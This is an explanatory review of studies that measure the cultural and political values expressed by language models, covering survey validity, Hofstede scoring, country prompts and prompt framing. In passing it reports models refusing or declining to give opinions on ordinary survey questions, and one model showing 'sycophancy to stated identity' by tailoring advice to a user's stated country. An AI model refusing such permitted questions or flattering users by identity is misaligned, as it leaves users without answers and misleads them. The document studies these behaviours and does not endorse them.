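The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion, sex and authority, and offers four options, none of them neutral. Its format resembles that of many GlobalOpinionQA questions, although it is not a survey of national values. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options.

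Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and tested ten models in January 2024. Three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, answered 75.8% of them. Of 100 sampled invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 refused to answer. Many of these models would therefore rarely give the forced answer without being told to choose.

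Models also respond differently to prompts that pressure them to answer. When the prompt said that the user would lose their job if the model didn't answer, Llama 2 models largely stopped giving valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave many. GPT-4 gave few or none under any wording. If a study compares models using only one such prompt, the differences it finds will therefore partly reflect how each model responds to that prompt.

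With a forcing prompt in place, Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical ways of asking for an opinion. GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 23 of 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions moved it further on the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. These results are compatible with the better paraphrase figures of Kamal and colleagues, because a model that contradicts itself under one wording in ten still has a consistency score of 0.9.

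Even so, both models stayed in the same quarter of the map under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defends the test by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. Concluding that a model leans towards secular or self-expression values is therefore safer than concluding that it is closer to Sweden than to Norway.

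### Distances from published Hofstede scores

The Values Survey Module would have a further problem even if a model gave the same answers under every prompt. A model is not a matched sample, and *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reports the questionnaire manual's warning that new scores are not comparable with the published ones.

Nobody has published the constants (C in the scoring formula) behind the national scores, and the choice of constant can change which country a model is closest to. Suppose a model's power distance score is 0 before the constant is added. The published scores are 40 for the United States and 95 for Saudi Arabia. If C is 50, the model is 10 points from the United States and 45 from Saudi Arabia. If C is 90, the same answers put it 50 points from the United States and 5 from Saudi Arabia.

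The current questionnaire also fails to reproduce the published scores when people answer it. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Eriksson and Gerlach analysed the answers of 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students, to the questions for three dimensions. The correlation with the published scores was 0.17 for power distance, 0.23 for individualism and 0.28 for indulgence. The four questions for each dimension also did not measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha measures whether questions vary together, and the usual rule of thumb is that it should be at least 0.70. For these dimensions it was −0.71, 0.04 and 0.31. A model that answered exactly as these respondents did would therefore appear badly misaligned with many of their countries.

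The published scores can also change. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* states that the company updated its scores for individualism and long-term orientation in 2023, after a replication in 56 countries. Two studies of the same model may therefore compare it with different scores.

These problems undermine any claim about how far a model is from a country's published score, or which country it is closest to, but some results in the studies that make such claims still hold. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* treats the published scores as "ground truth", so its finding that models are far from them is unreliable. Its finding that the models' answers for different countries lie close together still holds, because any constant in the models' scores cancels out when one is subtracted from another. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) lists models' scores under American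 and Chinese prompts, so readers can do the same subtraction there.

Asseri and Asseri built their study around such differences. They tested JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each option instead of generating text, so there are no refusals to handle. It answered the 24 questions as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched on age and gender, and with no persona. With two languages and eight versions of the request, this produced 288,000 answers.

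Let d be the Saudi score minus the American score in JEV's answers, and h the same difference in the published scores. Both are lists of six numbers, one for each dimension. The two main measures are:

- share covered = (d · h) / |h|²
- discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

The share covered measures how far the model moves in the published direction. The discrepancy also counts movement in other directions. A model that answered identically for both countries would have a share of 0% and a discrepancy of 100%, while a perfect match would have a share of 100% and a discrepancy of 0%.

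JEV covered 87% of the difference in English and 62% in Arabic, but the discrepancy was about 60% in both languages, so the share covered would, on its own, make the English result look nearly right. The discrepancy came mainly from long-term orientation, where Saudi personas scored 33 points below American ones, although the published Saudi score is 10 points higher.

Across the eight request designs, the English share ranged from 87% to 107% and the Arabic share from 42% to 72%, but the overall direction never reversed. Putting the survey questions in Arabic lowered the share by about 30 points, while putting the instructions and persona description in Arabic lowered it by about 4. Translating a questionnaire can therefore affect the result more than translating the rest of the prompt.

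Age mattered almost as much as nationality. Older Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, while the gap between Saudi and American personas in English was 74 points. Samples therefore need to be matched by age, because comparing young Americans with older Saudis would mix the two effects. With no persona, JEV's answers were closer to those of its American personas in 15 of the 16 combinations of design and language. The published difference also comes from unmatched samples, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well JEV represents Saudis and Americans.

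### Do survey answers predict advice, essays and decisions?

Tao and colleagues themselves advise caution in generalising from a chatbot's survey answers to tasks such as drafting a text or helping with a decision, which people ask for much more often.

Röttger and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same 62 propositions. The prompts still required a clear position. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing, with at least 99% accuracy against human labels. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in prose. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Random noise would have produced reversals in both directions, so the format seems to push answers one way.

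Khan and colleagues looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each Hofstede dimension, and the five models rated them. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had effects of 0.03 to 0.09. Giving the model the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had effects of up to 0.37, and asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on long-term orientation. If preferences in the task change this much, a survey score can hardly predict them. However, the rewritten letters may have differed in quality, and people in different roles could reasonably look for different things.

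Asking a model for advice is closer to ordinary use than asking it survey questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas that ended with "What should I do?" and scored the advice from collectivist to individualist. It made 840 requests covering ten countries and compared the advice with people's answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). It didn't compare the advice with the same models' survey answers, so it can't show whether one predicts the other. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and open answers from the same models. A jury of models scored the open answers, and its own cultural leanings could affect those scores.

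Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the ten Inglehart-Welzel indicators into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers recorded the probability of each option for three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. With direct questions, Llama's refusal rate reached 30% under the most detailed country prompt, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. With dilemmas, all three models appeared more secular and more inclined to self-expression than with direct questions.

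They also checked the dilemmas with people, which few studies of models do. Sixty-five Vietnamese respondents answered the ten survey questions and three matching dilemmas for each question. The table shows how strongly their survey answers correlated with their dilemma answers.

| Subject | Correlation between survey answer and choices |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 |
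| Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Children's independence or obedience | 0.41 |
| Happiness | 0.20 |
| Petition signing | 0.13 |
| National pride | 0.12 |
| Abortion | 0.07 |
| Aims for the country | −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.30 |

Dang and colleagues count six of the ten subjects as validated: the first four, trust, and abortion, which passed a different statistical test. Trust is a doubtful success because its correlation is significant but negative. This suggests that people who expressed more trust in the survey chose the less trusting options in the dilemmas. The happiness dilemmas failed because they asked people to choose between happiness and duty rather than say how happy they were.

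For religion, authority and homosexuality, survey answers predict people's choices in imagined situations. The same may not be true of a model's answers, and the test still forces a choice between two options. Placing the results on the Inglehart-Welzel map adds another problem, because the researchers convert probabilities directly into survey ratings. A 70% probability of the secular option becomes 7.3 on a ten-point scale, but a person likely to choose that option might hold the view strongly or weakly.

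### Which objections the remedies meet

**Averaging over wordings and orders** reduces the effect of accidents of phrasing. *Measuring the Machine* used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each WVS question, and *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can randomise the order of questions and options. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the versions share, such as the difference between multiple-choice answers and prose. It can also hide the failure of a model that always picks the first option. Over all possible orders, that model appears to choose every option equally often, just as a blind guess would, and this can score well on several distance measures. Researchers should therefore report the variation between versions as well as the average.

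Sampling many answers and measuring their distribution addresses the objection that a single answer cannot represent a divided population. Libovický recommends dozens of samples and several measures. But measures that take one question at a time don't capture how opinions on different questions are related, so he treated each conversation as one respondent and compared the correlations between answers with those among people. The Mistral setting whose average answers were closest to Americans' was 1.62 from the American pattern of correlations, whereas human populations were only 0.64 to 0.95 from one another.

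Human validation can show that a new test measures the intended value in people. Dang and colleagues' check confirmed this for some subjects and found weak dilemmas for others. Human validation cannot show that a model's answers to the test predict its behaviour elsewhere, because that requires samples of that behaviour.

Reporting coverage shows when two averages are based on different questions, which also matters when comparing languages. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) tested open models on 699 statements about subjects such as immigration and LGBTQI rights. Refusals varied between models and were more common for statements in English or translated into it. Coverage figures do not show what the missing answers would have been.

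None of these remedies makes a distance from a published Hofstede score meaningful.

To be usable, a score should come with:

- the model version, date, exact prompts and sampling settings
- the variation across option orders, wordings and scale formats, next to the differences between countries on the same measure
- the share of questions answered, by country and language
- results from more than one measure, with a blind guess for comparison
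- for the VSM, differences between matched prompts instead of distances from published scores
- for any claim about advice or writing, results from that task

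## Whose values does a model express by default, and does naming a country change them?

Most research on these questions builds on a study that Tao and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. They asked five models, which OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, and compared the answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, all five models fell on the self-expression side of the map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries and far from African and Islamic ones.

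GPT-4o was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands; GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland; and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, though it was at least 0.86 units from each. Jordan was furthest from all four models, at 4.10 to 5.14 units. The United States is not among the three closest countries for any of these models, so "Western" describes their default answers better than "American". The five models varied more on the traditional to secular-rational axis, with no trend from older to newer versions.

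Tao and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the lean towards self-expression: the English prompts, the mix of text in the training data, and the values of a development team based in the United States. All five models shared all three, so the study can't separate their effects.

### What one sentence about a country changed

The researchers then named each of the 107 countries in the prompt in turn. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and each country's position on the map.

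| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction | Countries with a closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

The prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries with the three later models, but that share does not measure how much the match improved. GPT-3 moved closer to 80.4% of countries, yet its average distance from them barely fell. Even GPT-4o remained an average of 1.57 units from each country, roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

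For the other 19% to 29% of countries, naming the country either didn't help or made the match worse. With GPT-4o, the distance grew most for Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland (2.0 to 2.2 units), followed by Taiwan (1.5 units). GPT-4o matched the four European countries well by default. When the prompt named them, its answers ended up further from them than from the average country, which suggests the original match was a coincidence and not knowledge of what Finns or the Swiss think.

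### Do newer models still lean the same way?

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test in English with 12 models between May and July 2026. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the others included GPT-4o and several small American, European and Chinese models. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, all on the self-expression side.

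The models' exact positions varied widely. On the survival to self-expression axis, GPT-4o scored 3.66 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 1.28. On the other axis, the ten models ranged from −1.72 (clearly traditional) to 3.96 (very secular). Writing the instructions in a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative wordings. The evidence that the models share a lean towards self-expression is therefore much stronger than the evidence for which country any one model is closest to.

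In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested the newest models in this line of research (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model what percentage of a population would choose each answer, describing the population either as "a population of adults" or as the people of a named country.

When the prompt named no country, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced this to between 0.15 and 0.24. One unit on this map covers more cultural difference than one unit on Tao and colleagues' map, so only the proportions are comparable. Naming the country reduced the distance by 61% to 71% here, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the older study. Placing every country at the centre of this map would give an average distance of 0.40 units,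 so the models did worse than that when no country was named and much better when one was.

This improvement may not be due entirely to newer models. Daryani and colleagues asked for a prediction about a population, while Tao and colleagues asked the model to answer as one person. The two studies also use different sets of countries and different methods of calculating positions.

The remaining errors follow some patterns:

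- Qwen, GPT and Claude still placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.12, 0.09 and 0.04 units. Gemini did not.
- The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst, although Daryani and colleagues note that most of these countries have plenty of web text in their own languages.
- The models' answers often fitted an older survey better than the latest one. On average, the best-fitting survey was 4.5 years older than the latest for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference.

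### Comparisons with Hofstede's scores

*The American Ghost in the Machine*, from December 2025, used the Values Survey Module (VSM) instead of the World Values Survey (WVS). It compared eight models with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The distances below are summed over Hofstede's six dimensions and come from prompts that named no country.

| Model | Closest of the six countries | Distance |
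|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| Mistral Large | None within 120 | – |

China was the country furthest from the two DeepSeek models, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company. The average difference was more than 40 points per dimension.

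The results for GPT-4 conflict with the older study, which placed it near Australia and Iceland and furthest from Jordan. The choice of questionnaire probably explains much of the conflict, because the VSM has no questions about God, abortion or homosexuality. The list of countries also matters, because a model that resembled Finland would still be matched to one of the six, and the nearest might well be the United States or France. Distances from published VSM scores also depend on the constants that researchers choose, so these rankings are weak evidence.

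Naming a country reduced the total distance to the six countries for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. (The paper gives 30.87%, which is the reduction as a share of the new total.) Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases.

Across all eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When the prompt named France, every model was closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. The paper attributes this to American dominance within the West, but the choice of constants could also be responsible, because it can determine whether the same shift moves a model toward or away from a country's score.

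*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* gave the VSM to five American and five Chinese models in 20 languages. It named a country in every prompt, so it tested how the models adapt and not their default answers. India had the smallest raw difference between the models' answers and the published scores. But India is close to the average of the 20 countries, and the models gave fairly average answers whichever country the prompt named. The researchers therefore ranked countries by a different measure:

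- deviation ratio = country's distance from the average of all countries / models' distance from the country

A ratio of 1 means the models did no better than guessing the average scores for every country. The United States had the highest ratio, 1.99, so the models' error there was about half that of this guess. Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored between 1.02 and 1.13. The other 15 countries scored below 1, including China at 0.87 and Bangladesh at 0.59, so the guess would have been closer than the models.

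### Do models carry the values of the country that built them?

The DeepSeek results and the 20-country evaluation are evidence against the idea that developers pass on their own country's values, which would make Chinese models closer to Chinese people than American models are. In the 20-country evaluation, Chinese and American models both matched the United States better than China, and the Chinese models matched the United States even better than the American ones did.

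A larger comparison avoids the problems with the VSM. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires. The first consisted of 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and accepting a bribe can be justified. The second, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, measures how much people care about matters such as loyalty, authority and preventing harm. The study compared the models' answers in Chinese with those of Chinese people and their answers in English with those of Americans.

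Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of ratings have the same pattern of highs and lows. On both questionnaires, all the models that could be scored were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. On the WVS questions, similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese developers, a difference about a tenth the size of the gap itself. Telling a model that it was a Chinese national also reduced the gap only slightly.

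The main WVS comparison leaves out five models, including ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o, because they refused to answer some of the questions every time. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so being closer to Americans on that test is not by itself a sign of American values. But the difference between similarity to Americans and similarity to Chinese people was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average.

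A few subjects account for much of the models' lean toward American values. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and rated hitting children and claiming benefits illegally less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". A panel of the same four models had scored what agreeing with each statement would imply on each of Hofstede's six dimensions, and people checked a sample of the scores. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in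 the same direction as American and Chinese people.

The design helps to produce this result. The main comparison uses only statements on which the two groups disagreed, which guarantees a difference between them and exaggerates its size. It also puts the questions to the American models in English and to the Chinese models in Chinese, so language could be responsible. The researchers separately report each model's average over all the relevant statements in English, on a scale from −2 to 2:

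| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |

On every dimension, the gap between the two American models is larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. On long-term orientation, GPT-4.1 scores the same as Qwen, and Llama scores the same as DeepSeek. Negru and colleagues note that DeepSeek often resembles the American models, while Qwen is closer to what they expected of a Chinese model.

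In *AI models as cultural beings* (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026), Tan, Han and colleagues also found a difference between countries. They gave multiple-choice questions from psychological scales to versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and of ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Both chatbots largely reflected the norms, values and thinking styles of the culture their training data came from. In a further experiment, people whose cultural background matched the model's produced more useful solutions to local problems, though not more original ones. The match made no such difference for global problems.

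Prompt language could produce the same pattern. According to MIT Sloan, a team led by its researcher Lu found that GPT and ERNIE both stressed independence and analytic thinking in English, and interdependence and holistic thinking in Chinese. Testing each chatbot only in its home language would then make them look culturally different even if their developers' nationality had no effect. However, Sun and Wang (2025) argue in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* that the team's finding is not robust.

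The choice of questions and the age of the models may also matter. Tan and colleagues tested social norms and thinking styles in early versions of ErnieBot, while Haslett and colleagues tested moral judgements in ERNIE 4.5 and found them closer to those of Americans. A model could reason in a style more common in China and still judge divorce or homosexuality as a typical American would.

A developer's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of a model's answers to value questions. Models from different companies in the same country can differ widely, and not only on Hofstede's dimensions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which compares how models judge political figures, places Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite extremes among American models. Building a model for a particular population doesn't guarantee that it will match that population's values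 either. AceGPT-7B, trained for Arabic speakers, has no position on Nguyen and Ahmad's map because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese models lean towards American values because they share much of their training with American ones. About half of web text is in English, some developers may have trained their models on the output of GPT models, and companies in both countries train their models to be harmless, which may favour American views of what counts as harm. They call these explanations speculative because the companies do not publish their training data.

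## Does it matter how the country is brought into the prompt?

A prompt can state that the user comes from a country (user framing), ask the model to answer as if it were a person from there (persona framing), or ask it to predict how such a person would answer (third-person framing). Most studies test only one of these framings. For example, Tao and colleagues used persona framing, while Durmus and colleagues used third-person framing.

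In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues compared all three, along with a prompt that changed only the language of the question. They collected 21,008 responses to 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions from four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 13 language-country pairs covered three countries each for Arabic, English and Spanish, and one each for French, Hindi, Russian and Chinese.

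### One question in four wordings

One of the WVS items is the statement "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer", with four options from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The reference group for Kenya answered the survey in English, so the prompts for Kenya are in English too. Only the words before the question differ:

| Framing | Words before the question |
|---|---|
| Language only | None |
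| User | I am from Kenya. |
| Persona | Answer as if you are from Kenya. |
| Third person | How do you think someone from Kenya would answer? |

Every version of the prompt ends with an instruction to use one of the listed options and, if unsure, to choose the one that "best matches your view". In the third-person version, this conflicts with the request for somebody else's view, so the results may understate how well the models can predict other people's views.

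The user version doesn't ask the model to change its answer, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. A small change under this wording is therefore not necessarily a failure.

For the ten pairs in languages other than English, the prompt is in the country's language, but the default answer it is compared with is always in English. The scores for Jordan or Russia therefore combine the effects of translating the prompt and naming the country. The language-only prompt gives a rough idea of the translation effect, although the researchers compare its answers with those of everyone interviewed in that language.

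### How much closer each framing brought the answers

The table shows directional alignment, which is how much closer the model's answer is to the survey answers with a given prompt than by default. The last column shows the share of questions with a usable answer under third-person framing.

| Model | Language only | User | Persona | Third person | Coverage, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
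| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

Third-person framing worked best for three of the four models, but even the largest gains were small. GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's fell by a similar proportion, Qwen's by 11% and Claude's by 6%.

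The framings also differ in how much of the change they cause is toward the survey. User framing changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to the survey. Third-person framing changed them by 0.261 and brought them 0.073 closer. Claude's answers also changed more under third-person framing (0.209) than under user framing (0.150), but third-person framing brought them almost no closer to the survey than user framing did.

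The evidence that third-person framing works better than persona framing is strongest for GPT-5.4. Third-person framing did better for all 13 pairs, and coverage was almost the same under both framings. Third-person framing also did better for all 13 pairs with Gemini, but Gemini's coverage fell from 86.1% to 79.0%, so the two averages are based on different sets of questions. With Qwen, third-person framing did better for 11 pairs. With Claude, it did better for only 7, which is about what we would expect if the two framings were equally good.

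The ranking didn't hold for two smaller models built for particular languages. For the three Arabic-speaking countries, Jais-2-8B-Chat scored 0.011 with user framing, 0.004 with persona framing and −0.022 with third-person framing. For Russia, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B scored 0.020 with persona framing and 0.010 with third-person framing, while GPT-5.4 rose from 0.012 to 0.081. Airavata, a Hindi model, scored 0.031 for India with both persona and third-person framing. Prediction may require a more capable model, but these models differ from the larger ones in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

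User framing is the closest of the three to ordinary use, since people often mention where they live. It can affect advice as well as survey answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, all three models gave more collectivist advice when the user stated a country than when an English prompt named none. One model followed the stated country whatever language the user wrote in, which the paper calls "sycophancy to stated identity".

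### Which topics and countries improve

Under third-person framing, alignment improved most on questions about religion and science, where directional alignment was 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini. These questions were also Claude's clearest success. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also did well on economic fairness and work (0.111 and 0.130), and Qwen did well on gender and social inclusion (0.090). The questions with the largest gains include belief in God, the importance of God, and the choice between freedom and security.

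Alignment improved little or got worse on questions about institutional trust, fair elections, corruption and the essentials of democracy. Qwen's alignment was slightly negative on democracy and governance (−0.014) and on trust and institutions (−0.022). GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less optimistic.

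Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models can reproduce conspicuous differences between countries but lack detailed knowledge of each country's institutions. The measure may exaggerate this contrast because a single response can't closely match people who disagree with each other. Nearly all Jordanians might give the same answer about God, which one response can match closely, but no single response can match people who are divided over whether to trust the courts.

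The same countries gained most with nearly every model. Jordan had the largest gain with three of the four models, and Colombia, Kenya, Egypt, China and India also ranked high. Across the three Arabic-speaking countries, third-person gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude to 0.121 for Gemini. GPT-5.4's gains were only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for French-speaking Canadians and 0.010 for Great Britain.

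The models' default answers are probably already closer to these three countries, which leaves less room for improvement. That can't explain Qwen's results, because its answers moved away from all three. About a quarter of its scorable answers for these countries improved, and about 40% got worse. The prompt seems to have made Qwen change answers that were better left unchanged, much as naming Finland did with GPT-4o.

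### Why might prediction work better than role play?

Wedgwood and colleagues' explanation is that with third-person framing the model has to predict somebody else's answer, while with user and persona framing it still gives its own, adjusted for a country. This is an interpretation of the scores, and the experiment doesn't test it separately.

Other studies offer indirect support. Models do better when they state percentages for a group than when they simulate its answers, which Meister and colleagues call a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the distribution a model states for a group with the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. In tests of six models on three datasets, the most likely answer often differed between the two. A model can therefore have information about a group that it does not use when answering as that group.

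However, both studies changed the format of the answer, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues changed the request and always asked for one option. The results for Anthropic's models also don't match well. Meister and colleagues found particularly large gaps for some of them in 2024, which suggests that asking Claude to predict should help. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with third-person framing than with persona framing.

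More direct comparisons found little or no advantage in asking the model for a prediction instead of role play. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tried 14 wordings of a country prompt, including one that began with "Predict how". The wording had only a modest effect on the error. The best version was a role-play prompt that asked the model to take part in a social science simulation and embrace the person's values as its own.

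Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared prompt formats for groups within the United States, using 100 questions from American opinion polls. They told five open models to be a member of a group ("You are a Hispanic woman"), to think of such a person, or to continue an interview in which the person had already stated their gender and ethnicity. OLMo-2-7B came closest to the human answers, with an average distance of 0.14 in each of the first two formats and 0.12 in the interview format when the identity was stated outright. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers.

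These studies are not exact replications. Abels and colleagues compared average answers instead of distributions, and asking a model to "think of" a person is a weaker request than asking it to predict that person's answer. Still, the studies make it unlikely that third-person framing is best for every model and population. Its advantage is well supported for GPT-5.4 on these WVS questions but needs testing elsewhere.

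### Names, jobs and other indirect cues

Users rarely begin by stating their nationality, but a conversation may contain clues to it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use such clues. They built conversations in which the user, for instance, mentions a French shop or writes a phone number in the French format, then asks about the temperature shown in a picture. A model that recognises that the user is French should answer in Celsius.

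With one clue, the best model from each of four families identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two clues almost always. Their choice of units improved much more slowly with added clues. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap between recognising the country and choosing the right units. Units of measurement have a correct answer in each country, so this result may not carry over to values. It shows that a model can recognise a user's country without applying that knowledge, and that an explicit instruction can help.

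Names are an even weaker clue to the country. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, placed eight models on the Inglehart-Welzel map and compared them with eight countries. Names affected the models' answers, but less reliably than stating the country did. A model's response to names was also unrelated to its response to explicit country prompts, so testing one does not show how the model responds to the other.

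Lutz and colleagues found that introducing a person by name ("Ms. Hernandez") instead of by group ("a Hispanic woman") made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped and more varied, and almost eliminated replies in languages other than English. It didn't bring survey answers closer to those of the group. Some models also misinterpreted names, treating surnames common among Black Americans as those of people living in France.

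Prompts that give an occupation but no nationality also move models on the cultural map. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models that they were an average human being working in one of 234 jobs, then asked the ten map questions. Most answers stayed on the self-expression side, near Protestant Europe. The models answered more secularly as auditors and cybersecurity analysts, more traditionally as pastors, and closer to the middle of the map as police and military officers.

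The researchers had no survey of real auditors or pastors to compare with these answers, so the study measures how much the answers shift, not how well they match those groups' values. The result still matters for anyone who combines a job with a country in one prompt, because the job may shift the answers too.

### Letting a program write the prompt

Researchers who write country prompts by hand usually try only a few wordings. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, automated the search with DSPy, a software framework that optimises the wording of prompts. One model proposes instructions, and the model under test answers the ten Inglehart-Welzel questions under each one. The program measures the average distance on the map between the model's answers and the training countries, then keeps the instruction with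 the smallest distance.

They used 80% of the countries for each search and tested the best instruction on the remaining 20%, repeating this until every country had been in a test group. The table compares the results with those of a plain prompt, "You are a citizen of [country]." The optimised prompts come from MIPROv2, the method that worked best overall, with GPT-OSS-120B proposing the instructions.

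| Model | No country | Plain country prompt | Optimised prompt | Change from plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 | 39% further |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 59% closer |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 | 25% closer |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 19% closer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 23% closer |

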